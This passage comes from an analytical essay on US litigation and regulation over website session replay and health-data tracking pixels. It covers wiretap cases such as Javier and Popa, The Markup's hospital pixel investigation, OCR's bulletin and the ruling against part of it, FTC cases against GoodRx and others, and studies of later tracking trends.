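Websites have no equivalent of the App Store, so visitors who objected to recording had to find a law against it. Their lawyers turned to state wiretap statutes that require every party's consent. An early target was NaviStone, a marketing company whose code tracked visitors to retailers' sites and tried to identify them. Gizmodo published an analysis of NaviStone in 2017, and by the end of 2018 a visitor to the retailer Moosejaw's site had sued in California. Judge Chhabria let the case proceed in October 2019 because the company's code, as the plaintiff described it, worked like a wiretap.

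Most of the lawsuits came later. *Privacy Litigation 2021 Year in Review*, by Morrison Foerster, a law firm that defends companies, counted about 80 session replay cases in California and Florida, the earliest from 2020. One was *Graham v. Noom*, the FullStory case. Private suits over FullStory's recordings therefore came about three years after the Princeton study.

By January 2022, only 10 of the 80 cases were still pending. In California, Judge Laurel Beeler had ended three of them in August 2021, including the one against Noom, because she considered a replay vendor a tool the website uses, like a tape recorder. In Florida, a state judge ruled for Spirit Airlines that June because he read the state's wiretap statute to exclude software that tracks a visitor's movements on a website. A federal judge ruled for Costco in September because he thought the recordings did not capture the contents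 of any communication. He compared them to a store's security camera footage.

The store camera is a good comparison for mouse movements and scrolling but a weaker one for typing, because a camera doesn't normally read what a customer writes on a form. A recording that includes a card number or a medical condition contains what the visitor told the company, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "contents."

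Plaintiffs almost stopped filing new cases after July 2021. They settled individually in some of the 70 closed cases and withdrew their claims in others, possibly after confidential settlements, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies paid or how much.

### Two appeals revive the claims

Florentino Javier visited a life insurance website in January 2019 and answered questions about his medical history to get a quote. The site's owner, Assurance IQ, used ActiveProspect's TrustedForm software, which records people as they fill in a form so that the website can later prove they agreed to be contacted. Javier learned of the recording only when his lawyer sent a letter alleging violations of a telemarketing law and received the video in reply. He sued under CIPA on April 24, 2020.

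The trial judge dismissed the case twice because Javier had accepted the site's privacy policy when he clicked "View My Quote." The Ninth Circuit reversed on May 31, 2022. TrustedForm had been recording since Javier started the form, and the judges held that consent under CIPA has to come before the recording.

The other appeal was in a case brought by Ashley Popa. In 2018 she looked for pet stairs on the Harriet Carter Gifts website, entered her email address, put a set in her cart and left without buying. NaviStone's code made her browser report which pages she visited and when she added the stairs. She sued both companies in Pennsylvania in 2019. The trial judge ruled against her, reasoning that her browser had communicated directly with NaviStone's server, so NaviStone was a party to the communication and could not have intercepted it.

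Judge Ambro rejected this reasoning in August 2022, in the Third Circuit's *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts Inc*. Pennsylvania's statute lacks the federal Wiretap Act's express exemption for a party to a communication. Pennsylvania courts had read such an exemption into the statute in cases where police officers posed as someone else in a chat room or by text message. In 2012 the legislature added an exemption for such officers, and Ambro inferred that it had not wanted a general one. He added that a general exemption would defeat the rule that everyone must consent, since any participant could then record the others in secret.

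The companies reasonably replied that the legislature passed the amendment to protect police work and may not have meant to decide anything about other parties. But Ambro's second point is harder to answer, because it depends on the statute as a whole and not on what legislators intended in 2012.

He also held that the interception took place at Popa's browser, not at NaviStone's server in Virginia, so a vendor could not avoid Pennsylvania law by keeping its servers outside the state. The Third Circuit revised the opinion in October 2022 without changing the result.

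Lawyers began filing class actions again. *Wiretap Litigation Risks When Using Website Support Technologies* (2022), by Covington, the firm that had defended FullStory, attributed the new wave to these two rulings and noted that plaintiffs were turning to Pennsylvania, Washington and Massachusetts.

### Is the vendor an extension of the website or an eavesdropper?

Section 631 of CIPA requires a third party, and the Ninth Circuit had not decided whether ActiveProspect was one. Judge Charles Breyer of the Northern District of California took up that question on January 5, 2023, in *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC*. He started from two old California cases about telephone calls. In *Rogers v. Ulrich*, a man secretly taped his own call and was not liable under section 631, because a person cannot eavesdrop on his own conversation. In *Ribas v. Clark*, a woman asked a friend to listen in secretly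 while she spoke with her former husband, and the California Supreme Court held that this was eavesdropping. A session replay vendor has something in common with both the tape recorder in *Rogers* and the friend in *Ribas*.

The argument for treating the vendor as a tape recorder starts from the website's right to record its own visitors. Breyer accepted that Javier would have had no claim if Assurance had written TrustedForm itself. Javier seems no worse off because Assurance rented the same software, provided that ActiveProspect only stored the recording for Assurance. Beeler had reasoned this way about FullStory, and Judge Alsup did the same about TrustedForm in December 2022. The companies that lost on this point, such as NaviStone and Facebook, were accused of using the data for themselves.

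Breyer disagreed for two reasons. First, one clause of section 631 bans reading a communication in transit, and another bans using what was learned that way. If a vendor violated the first clause only if it used the data, the second would be redundant. Second, the court in *Ribas* was concerned with the speaker's right to decide who hears him firsthand, and had not asked what the friend intended to do with what she heard.

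He asked instead whether the vendor, unlike a tape recorder, is capable of using the recording for its own purposes. This test helps plaintiffs in practice because, before suing, a visitor can often find out what a vendor could do with its recordings but rarely what it actually does with them.

The capability test is easy to meet, however. Breyer applied it to ActiveProspect again in *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc.* (Northern District of California, 2025), this time with evidence of how TrustedForm worked. ActiveProspect could not search its recordings for a particular person or retrieve them in bulk. A few employees could log in to customers' accounts and watch recordings, but as far as the evidence showed, they did so only for troubleshooting. Breyer still found that ActiveProspect could access the data and potentially use it.

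On that reading, almost any vendor with a support desk could count as an eavesdropper, and the tape recorder exception would cover little beyond software that a company runs on its own machines. This is a serious drawback, though it may follow from a statute about who gets to listen. A court has since applied the test beyond websites, to Google's AI transcription of phone calls in *Ambriz v. Google*.

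Neither Javier nor the plaintiffs in *Torres* won. Breyer dismissed Javier's claim as too late, because CIPA gives people one year to sue and Javier had waited 15 months. Javier argued that he could not have known about ActiveProspect. But he had assumed that Assurance was collecting his answers, and the privacy policy mentioned outside vendors that might monitor the site. The policy could start the one-year period even though it came too late to count as consent, because consent must come before a recording and notice need not. The rule is still harsh for a practice that visitors can't see, because with a discovery lag of more than a year, a claim can expire before the visitor learns of it. LexBlog (2023) reported that Breyer dismissed the case for good on June 9, 2023, which makes the resolution lag just over three years.

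The plaintiffs in *Torres* won class certification, but Breyer then ruled for the defendants in April 2025 because ActiveProspect had not read anything while it was in transit. Inside Privacy's *Court Grants Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes him as saying that recorded events become readable only "after they are stored and reassembled into a session replay." Chhabria ruled for the eating disorder clinic on similar grounds. On this view, a script that captures every keystroke live breaks the law only if someone also reads the keystrokes live or tries to.

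This leaves an odd gap in the protection of internet communications. Someone who tapped a phone line and listened to the recording that evening could be liable under another clause of section 631, which bans the tapping itself, but Breyer had noted in *Javier* that this clause does not apply to internet communications.

### Browsing as communication, and the question of injury

Massachusetts, one of the states plaintiffs had turned to, became much less promising for them in 2024. Kathleen Vita had looked up doctors for certain medical conditions on two hospitals' websites. Network for Public Health Law's *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* explains that the hospitals captured this browsing and passed it to third parties. Her case concerned advertising trackers, but its central question, whether browsing a website is a "communication" under the state's wiretap law, mattered just as much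 for session replay.

Massachusetts's highest court ruled for the hospitals on October 24, 2024. It found the state's 1968 wiretap law ambiguous and concluded that if the legislature wants the law's penalties to cover browsing of published information, "it must say so expressly" (Insurance Journal, *Tracking Web Users Does Not Violate Wiretap Law, Massachusetts High Court Rules*, 2024).

The strongest argument for this result is that the statute is criminal, and people should be able to tell from its text what could send them to prison. The argument against it is that a patient who searches a hospital's website for a cancer specialist is telling the hospital something, even if no person is listening. EPIC's *Massachusetts Top Court Rejects Privacy Arguments* cites a dissenting judge's view that the hospitals' disclosures about data collection had misled visitors.

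*Vita* suggests that Mass General Brigham, which had settled a case over similar trackers, had a better defense than it might have thought. Berman and Peña (2025) warned in *SLC* that hospitals may still be liable on other grounds.

Meanwhile, federal courts were considering whether session replay injures anyone. In September 2022, a month after her success in the Third Circuit, Popa sued over her visits to the Pet Supplies Plus website, which used Microsoft's replay software, Clarity. A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that breaking a statute causes such an injury only if the harm resembles one that courts have traditionally recognized. TransUnion had wrongly flagged people in its credit files as possible terrorists, and only those whose reports had gone to other businesses could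 sue.

In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, decided by the Ninth Circuit on August 26, 2025, Popa compared her injury to two traditional wrongs, intrusion on seclusion and publicity about private facts. Judge Rakoff found that it resembled neither. Both require something highly offensive, and Microsoft's Clarity had recorded at most her taste in pet products and the name of her street. He compared this to a store clerk watching which aisles are popular.

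Popa's lawyers replied that people have a right to conduct their affairs unobserved, "whether those affairs are sensitive or not," as quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms*. This is a good argument about wiretapping in general, since tapping a phone is wiretapping even if the listener hears only small talk. The Ninth Circuit answered that *TransUnion* requires judges to look at what happened to the particular plaintiff, and that little had happened to Popa.

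In *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*, the law professor Eric Goldman expected few if any session replay cases in the circuit's federal courts to survive the ruling. But Rakoff left room for cases about sensitive medical or financial information. A Walgreens customer whose recording linked her name to an antidepressant would have a much stronger claim of injury than someone shopping for her pet. By then, plaintiffs in California had also begun to rely on the state's pen register provision.

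Popa's first case also failed to meet the injury requirement. The Third Circuit had ruled in August 2025 that a visitor to GameStop's website suffered no concrete injury, because she had entered nothing sensitive or personal. Popa conceded that the same was true of her. In *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts, Inc* (2026), issued on March 26, the Third Circuit therefore ordered the case back to state court, where Popa had filed it before the companies moved it to federal court. The federal injury requirement does not bind state courts. NaviStone, which had won twice before the trial judge, asked the appeals court to decide the merits anyway, but the court said it had no power to. Seven years after Popa sued, her case had no final ruling on whether NaviStone had broken the law.

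## 2022 to 2024: A press investigation, federal action on health pixels, and a court ruling against part of it

While judges were deciding whether session replay counts as wiretapping, reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, tested hospital websites for the Meta Pixel. They published the results with the health news site STAT on June 16, 2022, by which time several hospitals had removed the pixel. A patient sued Meta the next day, and the federal health department later cited the article in its guidance on tracking.

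### What The Markup found on hospital websites

The Markup tested the websites of the 100 American hospitals that Newsweek ranked highest. According to its article *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites* (2022), 33 of the sites had a pixel that sent data to Facebook, along with the visitor's IP address, whenever someone clicked a button to schedule an appointment. Those 33 hospitals had reported more than 26 million admissions and outpatient visits in 2020.

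One of these messages, from University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center, gave Facebook a doctor's name and the search term the reporters had used to find her, "pregnancy termination." At Froedtert Hospital in Wisconsin, Facebook received the doctor's name and "Alzheimer's," which the reporters had picked from a menu of conditions. The booking form at Scripps Memorial Hospital sent Facebook the name, email address, phone number and zip code the reporters had entered. The pixel hashed those details first, but the reporters reversed most of the hashes with a free online tool.

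Patient portals are harder to test because only a patient can log in. The Markup therefore worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and offered an add-on that let volunteers share what the pixel sent while they browsed. The reporters found the pixel inside the portals of seven health systems and had data from real patients for five of them. Piedmont Healthcare in Georgia sent Facebook a patient's name, the doctor's name and the time of the next appointment. Novant Health in North Carolina sent a description of a patient's allergic reaction to a drug. When the reporters opened their own Novant account, the pixel also sent the name and dose of a medication and which button they clicked to answer a question about sexual orientation.

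Libert and Robinson had already shown that trackers were common on health pages and hospital sites, but neither had documented a named hospital sending a particular patient's prescription to Facebook. The 2016 lawsuit over Facebook's Like button had failed partly because the plaintiffs had only read public pages about illness. The new evidence avoided this weakness because messages inside a patient portal are not publicly available information.

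Most of the hospitals did not explain why they had installed the pixel. Houston Methodist, which had used it since 2017, gave the most detailed defense. A spokesperson argued that clicking "Schedule Appointment" doesn't mean someone booked an appointment, and that people often look for a doctor for a spouse or parent. She also said the hospital trusted Facebook to detect and reject health information. But Facebook introduced its filter for such data only in July 2020, and the company told New York's financial regulator that the filter was not yet fully accurate. The Markup could not determine whether Facebook had filtered out the data in these tests or used it for advertising.

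Houston Methodist removed the pixel a few days after sending this defense. By June 15, the day before publication, Froedtert and six other hospitals had removed it from their booking pages, and at least five of the seven health systems had removed it from their portals. Duke Health removed it on the day of publication. Reporters' questions therefore led at least a fifth of the 33 hospitals to change their booking pages before the investigation was published.

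Lawsuits hadn't always worked as well. Mass General Brigham settled the Massachusetts case over its trackers in January 2022 and seems to have then removed them from many of its hospitals' websites. But The Markup tested the site of one of its hospitals, Brigham and Women's Faulkner, and found the pixel still sending Facebook the doctor's name and specialty when someone clicked to request an appointment.

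At Houston Methodist, the discovery lag was between four and a half and five and a half years, depending on when in 2017 the hospital installed the pixel. The response lag for private plaintiffs was one day. Straube (2022) reported that an anonymous patient filed a class action against Meta on June 17, on behalf of "millions of other Americans." Her lawyers may well have been preparing the suit already, so the one-day lag is better evidence of their readiness than of how long it takes to build a case.

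### Hospitals report their own breaches

HIPAA requires a hospital that improperly discloses patient data to notify the patients and OCR. After The Markup's article, some hospitals concluded that their pixels had improperly disclosed patient data. Novant reported in August 2022 that the pixel might have exposed the data of about 1.36 million people. Advocate Aurora Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin and Illinois, reported about 3 million people that October. Kaiser Permanente, which runs hospitals and health insurance plans, reported 13.4 million in April 2024.

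Together the three reports covered nearly 18 million people, and OCR received them without having to investigate. The totals count everyone whose data a tracker might have sent, including people who only visited a few pages, and filing a report isn't an admission that the hospital broke the law.

New York's attorney general used the states' power to enforce HIPAA against NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital system in New York City. The hospital had used trackers on its website from June 2016 until June 2022, when it disabled them after the press coverage. It settled in December 2023 for $300,000. The trackers had been in use for six years when they were discovered, and the state reached the settlement about 18 months later.

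### OCR's bulletin and its revision

OCR issued its first guidance on trackers on December 1, 2022, five and a half months after The Markup's article. OCR called it a bulletin and presented it as a reminder of existing duties. The American Hospital Association's *OCR reminder* (2022) reported the next day that OCR's director, Melanie Fontes Rainer, had said health providers and insurers "must follow the law." The revised bulletin on the website of OCR's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), cites The Markup's article in a footnote as an example of the problem.

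OCR's advice depended on the type of page:

- On pages behind a login, such as a patient portal, trackers generally have access to protected health information, so HIPAA applies.
- On public pages about visiting hours or job openings, HIPAA doesn't apply, even if the tracker can identify the visitor.
- On a public page where someone books an appointment or enters symptoms, HIPAA applies if the tracker collects, for example, an email address or the reason for seeking care.
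- On a public page about a particular condition or a list of doctors, the original bulletin treated the visit together with the visitor's IP address as protected.

If HIPAA applied, a hospital had two main ways to keep using a tracker. It could get each patient's written authorization, or it could sign a business associate agreement, a contract that required the vendor to protect the data and limited what the vendor could do with it. The disclosure also had to be one that HIPAA permits. OCR said it was not enough to mention the tracker in a privacy policy or to show a banner asking visitors to accept cookies. It also said a vendor's promise to delete health information after receiving it was insufficient, which ruled out Houston Methodist's argument about Facebook's filter.

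This left hospitals little room to use the Meta Pixel on a booking page. Neither Meta nor the hospitals had told The Markup that they had such a contract, and an advertising company that wants to use the data itself has little reason to sign one. OCR suggested that hospitals could hire another company to remove identifying details before the data reached the advertiser.

OCR revised the bulletin on March 18, 2024, while hospitals were challenging it in court. The main change was that the record of a visit to a public page about medical conditions was now protected only if the visit related to the visitor's own health. In OCR's example, two people look at the same hospital's list of cancer services. Sharing the record of a student's visit for a term paper discloses nothing protected, but the record of a visit by a man seeking a second opinion on his brain tumor is protected if it identifies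 him.

A hospital can't apply the distinction, because the pixel sends the same data in both cases and the hospital can't tell who has the tumor. The distinction does make sense as an account of what patients want to keep private.

### The FTC's cases against health apps

The FTC, which generally can't sue nonprofit hospitals, pursued health companies that HIPAA mostly doesn't cover. Its case against GoodRx has the best-documented timeline because the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed on the FTC's behalf, quotes the company's internal emails and describes its advertising campaigns.

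GoodRx offers coupons for prescription drugs. In 2017 it configured a Facebook pixel to report which coupon each visitor opened. GoodRx named two of its custom events "Drug Name" and "Drug Category," so Facebook might receive "Lipitor" and "high cholesterol" along with an IP address and a zip code. In May 2019 GoodRx set the pixel to also send names, email addresses and phone numbers. For much of this time, GoodRx promised in its privacy policy that it never gave advertisers information revealing a health condition.

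GoodRx also used the data to advertise. In August 2019 it compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, uploaded their contact details to Facebook and gave the lists names such as "atorvastatin claims." Facebook matched the details to accounts, and GoodRx showed those users advertisements for the drugs they had bought. Other campaigns targeted people who had looked at pages about erectile dysfunction, sexually transmitted diseases or birth control. Marketing employees could arrange this kind of sharing without a formal review. Until 2020, nobody at the company was assigned to oversee its privacy practices as a whole.

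On February 25, 2020, Consumer Reports published its finding that GoodRx was sharing data about prescriptions with more than 20 companies (the date is given in the article's Spanish edition, *GoodRx ahorra dinero en medicamentos, pero también comparte datos*, 2020). The same day, GoodRx's chief technology officer wrote to colleagues that the company had no record of what it sent to each partner and why. Three days later, GoodRx apologized and said it had made changes so that Facebook would never receive this information again. But some visitors' browsers had stored the old pixel, which kept sending health information about several thousand people until at least November 2020.

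The Justice Department filed the case on February 1, 2023. The discovery lag was at least 30 months, since GoodRx was running campaigns based on the pixel's data by August 2017. The FTC's response lag was 35 months, nearly all of it after GoodRx had publicly apologized. The parties had already agreed to settle, so the resolution lag was close to zero. GoodRx paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million, or less than three cents for each of the roughly 55 million people who had used its services since 2017. The settlement also permanently banned GoodRx from sharing health data for advertising, which was much more significant than the penalty for a company that had built campaigns on this data. According to the FTC's announcement, GoodRx also had to ask the companies that had received the data to delete it.

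The timing of this first case under the Health Breach Notification Rule was awkward for the FTC. GoodRx had stopped sharing data with Facebook by about November 2020, ten months before the FTC published the broad reading of the rule that made such sharing a breach. In its complaint, the FTC addressed this by treating the failure to notify users as a continuing violation. GoodRx could have notified them after the FTC's statement in September 2021 and didn't, so I find it hard to call the penalty simply retroactive. But GoodRx settled, so no court tested the FTC's reading. Christine Wilson, who had dissented from the 2021 statement, voted for the case along with the other three commissioners.

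A month later the FTC announced its case against BetterHelp, an online therapy service. People who sign up answer a long questionnaire about their mental health, and the company repeatedly promised during it to keep the answers private, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines Online Therapy Company BetterHelp $7.8 Million for Sharing Health Data* (2023). The FTC alleged that BetterHelp nonetheless used email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire answers for advertising on Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest. One of the disclosures to Facebook covered more than 1.5 million people and took place between November 2018 and March 2020, according to MediaPost's *FTC Fines Therapy App $7.8 Million Over Privacy*. The news site Jezebel had reported on BetterHelp's data sharing in February 2020, the same month as the GoodRx exposé.

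The $7.8 million went to BetterHelp's customers, though headlines called it a fine. The FTC said this was the first time it had returned money to people over the misuse of their health data. It brought the case under the FTC Act alone and made the order final on July 14, 2023, a resolution lag of about four and a half months.

The FTC's second case under the Health Breach Notification Rule, in May 2023, concerned Premom, an app for tracking ovulation. Its developer, Easy Healthcare, had shared users' data through software built into the app, which serves much the same purpose as a website's pixel. A watchdog group, the International Digital Accountability Council, had raised concerns about the app in August 2020.

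Unlike the earlier cases, the two in April 2024 began after the companies themselves reported the sharing in 2023. Cerebral, an online mental health service, had used trackers since it started operating in October 2019, and it told OCR in March 2023 that they might have exposed the data of about 3.2 million people. Monument, which treats alcohol addiction online, had shared data with advertising platforms between 2020 and 2022. A 2018 law against deceptive practices in addiction treatment allowed the FTC to seek penalties from both companies for a first offense.

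| Company | Sharing became public | FTC announced its case | Months between | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx | February 2020 | February 2023 | 35 | $1.5 million penalty |
| BetterHelp | February 2020 | March 2023 | about 36 | $7.8 million to customers |
| Premom | August 2020 | May 2023 | about 33 | $100,000 federal penalty and $100,000 to two states and Washington, D.C. |
| Monument | Spring 2023 | April 2024 | about 12 | $2.5 million penalty, suspended because the company could not pay |
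| Cerebral | March 2023 | April 2024 | about 13 | More than $7 million, including $5.1 million in refunds over its cancellation practices |

The FTC took about a third as long over the last two cases as over the first three, probably partly because Cerebral and Monument had already conceded the basic facts, while investigators had to reconstruct what GoodRx had configured and when. The FTC also had a tested form of settlement by 2024. But five cases are too few to establish a trend, and all come from the small group that the FTC chose to pursue. The Markup's *The FTC Is Taking On Telehealth's Data Sharing Problem, Starting with GoodRx* (2023) reported that in December 2022 reporters had tested 50 websites that sold medication directly to consumers and found a tracking problem on 49.

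On July 20, 2023, the FTC and OCR tried to reach the rest by jointly sending nearly identical letters to about 130 hospital systems and telehealth companies. The agencies warned of trackers that "may be present on your website" and strongly encouraged each recipient to review the law and protect its users' data (HHS and FTC, *Use of Online Tracking Technologies*, 2023). They cited The Markup's December tests, the FTC's cases and OCR's bulletin, but accused no recipient of wrongdoing. One letter went to Advocate Aurora, which had reported its own breach nine months earlier.

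In April 2024 the FTC also finished the review of the Health Breach Notification Rule that it had opened in 2020. The amended rule, in force since July 29, 2024, made most of the 2021 statement binding, including its broad definition of a breach. This addressed the 2021 dissenters' complaint about procedure, but the commissioners again split three to two on substance, and the dissenters thought the new definitions went beyond what Congress had authorized.

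### American Hospital Association v. Becerra

OCR had skipped that kind of rulemaking, which left its bulletin more open to legal challenge. In November 2023, the American Hospital Association, the industry's main lobbying group, sued in federal court in Texas together with the Texas Hospital Association and hospital operators. They challenged only OCR's position that HIPAA applies when a tracker on a public page connects a visitor's IP address with a visit to a page about a specific condition or provider. Judge Mark Pittman called this pairing of IP address and page visit the "Proscribed Combination." The plaintiffs did not ask for permission to share data from patient portals.

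HIPAA protects health information only if it relates to an individual's health, care or payment for care, and either identifies that individual or gives a reasonable basis to believe it could be used to do so. The hospitals argued that a visit to a web page doesn't establish the first condition. If a tracker records that John Smith opened a page for booking dialysis appointments, he could be a patient, but he could also be a researcher, a hospital employee or someone helping his father.

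The hospitals also argued that OCR had invented a new duty. They said it had never before applied the definition to data from online trackers, and that federal agencies covered by HIPAA used trackers in the same way on their own health pages. The hospitals' supporters added that hospitals need analytics and mapping tools to run websites that patients can find and use.

OCR replied that the court had no jurisdiction, because the bulletin was not binding and only restated the law. Any penalty would come after an investigation, and a hospital could challenge it then. OCR also considered it common sense that some people who read about a condition on a hospital's website have that condition or want treatment there. In its view, HIPAA should protect a record of the visit because it can indicate something about the visitor's health.

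Pittman ruled for the hospitals on June 20, 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Opinion & Order*, 2024). On jurisdiction, he reasoned that a hospital has to obey the agency that enforces HIPAA, even before the agency penalizes anyone and whatever disclaimer it puts at the end of its guidance. The March revision didn't help OCR, because hospitals cannot know why someone visits a page and would have to treat every visit as protected to be safe.

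On the first condition, Pittman relied on the words "relates to," since Congress could have written "may relate to" but didn't. He accepted that many visitors, perhaps most, come to these pages because of their own health, but he thought a probability was not enough. The phrase "reasonable basis" appears only in the condition about identity, and he held that OCR could not apply it to the condition about health.

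The court's reading of the text is careful, and it exposes a problem with the revised bulletin, which made a hospital's legal duty depend on a fact the hospital could not know. But if likely connections to a person's health never count, a hospital is free to tell an advertising company that a named person has read its page on chemotherapy side effects every day for a month. Most patients would consider that information related to their health.

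Pittman's reasoning on the second HIPAA condition, whether the information could identify the person, is less convincing. The HIPAA rules list IP addresses as identifiers. He answered mostly by repeating that the data could not show why the person had visited. In his summary, knowing Person A's identity and that she searched for Condition B doesn't establish that Person A has Condition B. That is true, but it bears on whether the information relates to her health, which he had already decided. A Facebook cookie containing the visitor's user ID identifies the account holder whether or not she is ill.

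Because Pittman found that OCR had exceeded its authority, he did not decide whether it should have asked for public comments first or whether its reasoning was arbitrary. He vacated the combination, so it no longer has legal effect, and declined to add an injunction because the hospitals did not need one. He wrote that the case was really "about power" and openly scorned HHS, accusing it of trying to change the definition and getting caught.

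### What survived the ruling

Pittman vacated only part of the revised bulletin, although the American Hospital Association's *Judge rules in favor of AHA, vacating HHS online tracking bulletin* (2024) described it to members as vacated. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (2024) explicitly left the rest of the bulletin with whatever legal force it had. Pittman had called much of that remaining guidance sound in his written opinion.

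So OCR's position still stood on patient portals, hospitals' apps for patients, login details entered on a portal's front page, booking forms and symptom checkers. Its view that a cookie banner is not a valid authorization also stood.

After the ruling, HIPAA still covers some of what The Markup found, but not all of it. The portal data from Piedmont and Novant is clearly still covered, and the contact details from Scripps's booking form most likely are too. If a hospital's pixel reports only that someone opened a page about Alzheimer's disease, the ruling puts that information outside HIPAA. The Froedtert test is harder to classify. The reporters chose "Alzheimer's" from a menu and then clicked to schedule an appointment, which resembles OCR's surviving example of a person who selects a reason for seeking care and books a visit. But a hospital could answer, as Houston Methodist did, that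 a click is not a booking and that the appointment might be for someone else. Pittman's reasoning would support that answer, even though his judgment left OCR's example in place.

HHS filed a notice of appeal on August 19, 2024 (Morrison Foerster, *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*), and dropped the appeal ten days later with the hospitals' consent (Healthcare Dive, 2024). HHS gave up the chance for the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, to reconsider Pittman's reading, but it also avoided a ruling that would have bound every federal trial court in three states.

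### OCR's enforcement record

OCR does not appear to have penalized any provider over a tracking pixel between December 2022, when it issued its bulletin, and July 2026, though a penalty may have gone unnoticed. In the revised bulletin, OCR said that its investigations of trackers would give priority to HIPAA's Security Rule, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks to electronic patient data, so a settlement over a poor risk assessment might not mention pixels. OCR also closes many investigations after a provider agrees to make changes, without publishing the details.

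Even so, OCR's enforcement record differs greatly from the FTC's. The FTC brought five cases in about 14 months and collected money in four of them. OCR had jurisdiction over the hospitals in The Markup's article and had breach reports from Novant, Advocate Aurora and Kaiser. New York settled with a hospital under the same federal law that OCR enforces.

Lack of resources is part of the explanation. OCR received more than 51,000 complaints in 2022, 69% more than in 2017. About two thirds concerned health privacy or security, and most of the rest concerned discrimination. Its annual budget stayed close to $40 million throughout this period, so each investigator had more to do. The same staff also had to handle large hacking incidents, which are usually easier cases than pixels because nobody disputes that the hackers had no right to the data.

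The lawsuit probably also discouraged OCR from penalizing hospitals. OCR had to defend the bulletin in court from November 2023, and a penalty against a hospital during that time would have invited another challenge. But the lawsuit cannot explain OCR's inaction in the first eleven months after the bulletin, or the lack of a case over patient portals, where the evidence was strongest and the hospitals had not contested OCR's position. A case limited to portals would have avoided the weakest part of the bulletin.

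In June 2024, HHS added a notice about the ruling to the bulletin's web page that said it was "evaluating its next steps." The notice was still there in July 2026, almost two years after HHS dropped its appeal.

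## What health websites changed after the federal action

OCR seems never to have penalized a provider over a tracking pixel, but health websites may still have changed in response to its bulletin, the joint letters or the lawsuits. The most detailed evidence comes from Ghani and colleagues, who worked out how health websites had configured the Meta Pixel in each year from 2017 to 2024.

### Reading old settings from the Internet Archive

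The Internet Archive has saved some of the scripts that hold each pixel's settings, so researchers can read settings that a website has long since changed. Ghani and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They listed 18,327 American health websites, about 3,300 from the American Hospital Association's database and the rest from a federal list of health providers. For comparison they used the 10,000 most popular websites of any kind.
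2. They opened archived copies of each home page from around January 1 and July 1 of every year and noted the ID number of any Meta pixel in the code.
3. They searched the archive for the script with that ID number and read the settings from it.

The comparison group helps to separate changes related to health from changes that Meta or the advertising market brought about everywhere.

The third step, finding the pixels' settings, is the weakest. Ghani and colleagues found a pixel on 2,917 health sites at some time during the eight years, but found settings for only 1,159 of them. For 2024 they had settings for 67 health sites, compared with 599 popular ones. A percentage based on 67 sites has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and these 67 may be unusual, since the archive visits well-known sites more often.

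Two checks make the results more credible. The trends were similar among sites with data for at least four of the eight years. In October 2025, Ghani and colleagues also read the settings directly on the 72 live health sites where they had found the pixel while testing the archive.

### Fewer Meta pixels, but not much less tracking

Ghani and colleagues found the Meta Pixel on 2,121 health sites in 2022 and 1,267 in 2024, a 40% drop. Its use on the popular sites fell by 27% over the same period. Health sites therefore seem to have had an extra reason to remove it, but much of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

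The timing suggests the joint letters were not the main reason for the decline on health sites. More than half of the decline came between 2022 and 2023. A site that dropped out of the count in 2023 should have had no pixel in either of that year's snapshots, so it had probably removed the pixel by about January 2023. That was a month after OCR's bulletin and more than six months before the letters. The Markup's investigation and the first lawsuits, both in June 2022, fit these dates better than the bulletin does. Some sites, however, may have dropped out only because the archive saved a poor copy.

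The evidence of the bulletin's effect is more direct for Google Analytics. Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Court Rules Against HHS Online Tracking Bulletin* reported that many health centers removed the tool in response and could no longer measure traffic on their own websites. The loss presumably affected some centers that had no interest in targeted advertising.

Most hospitals kept some kind of tracker, however. The best baseline is from 2021, when Friedman, Merchant and colleagues (2023), in *Widespread Third-Party Tracking On Hospital Websites Poses Privacy Risks For Patients*, examined the websites of 3,747 hospitals, nearly every acute care hospital in the country outside the federal system. They found that 98.6% of the sites transferred data to third parties. Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2023) gives the shares for individual companies: 98.5% of the sites sent data to Google's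 parent company, Alphabet, and 55.6% sent data to Meta. (Ghani and colleagues cite these two figures the wrong way round.)

About a year after the bulletin, an overlapping team repeated the measurement with a smaller sample. For *User Information Sharing and Hospital Website Privacy Policies*, McCoy, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the sites of 100 randomly selected hospitals between November 2023 and January 2024. They found that 96% still sent data to third parties, but the sample is too small to show a clear change from the earlier 98.6%. Third-party cookies were present on 86% of the sites, compared with 94.3% in 2021, so hospitals may have cut back a little. Only 40 of the hospitals had a privacy policy that named any of the companies receiving the data.

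Atasoy, McDonough and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond the click*, also found "no substantial decline" in tracking pixels at 1,201 large hospitals through 2023. This does not necessarily contradict the 40% decline, because they counted pixels from any outside company, so a hospital that removed Meta's pixel but kept one from Google would count as unchanged. Their data also ended a year earlier.

Later counts come mostly from companies that sell privacy products, and their samples differ too much to show a trend. Lokker found the Meta Pixel on 33% of healthcare websites in early 2024, according to The HIPAA Journal's *One-third of Healthcare Websites Still Use Meta Pixel Tracking Code*. This figure isn't comparable with the 55.6% from 2021, because Lokker's sample was not limited to hospitals, and Friedman and colleagues counted any transfer to Meta, with or without the pixel. In 2026 Piwik PRO and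 Verified Data scanned the sites of 59 major hospitals and clinics with a browser that signaled an objection to the sale or sharing of personal data. The HIPAA Journal's *Study of Healthcare Websites Shows Widespread and Risky Use of Tracking* reported that 73% of the sites ran advertising or marketing trackers anyway. The scan did not test whether these trackers transmitted health information.

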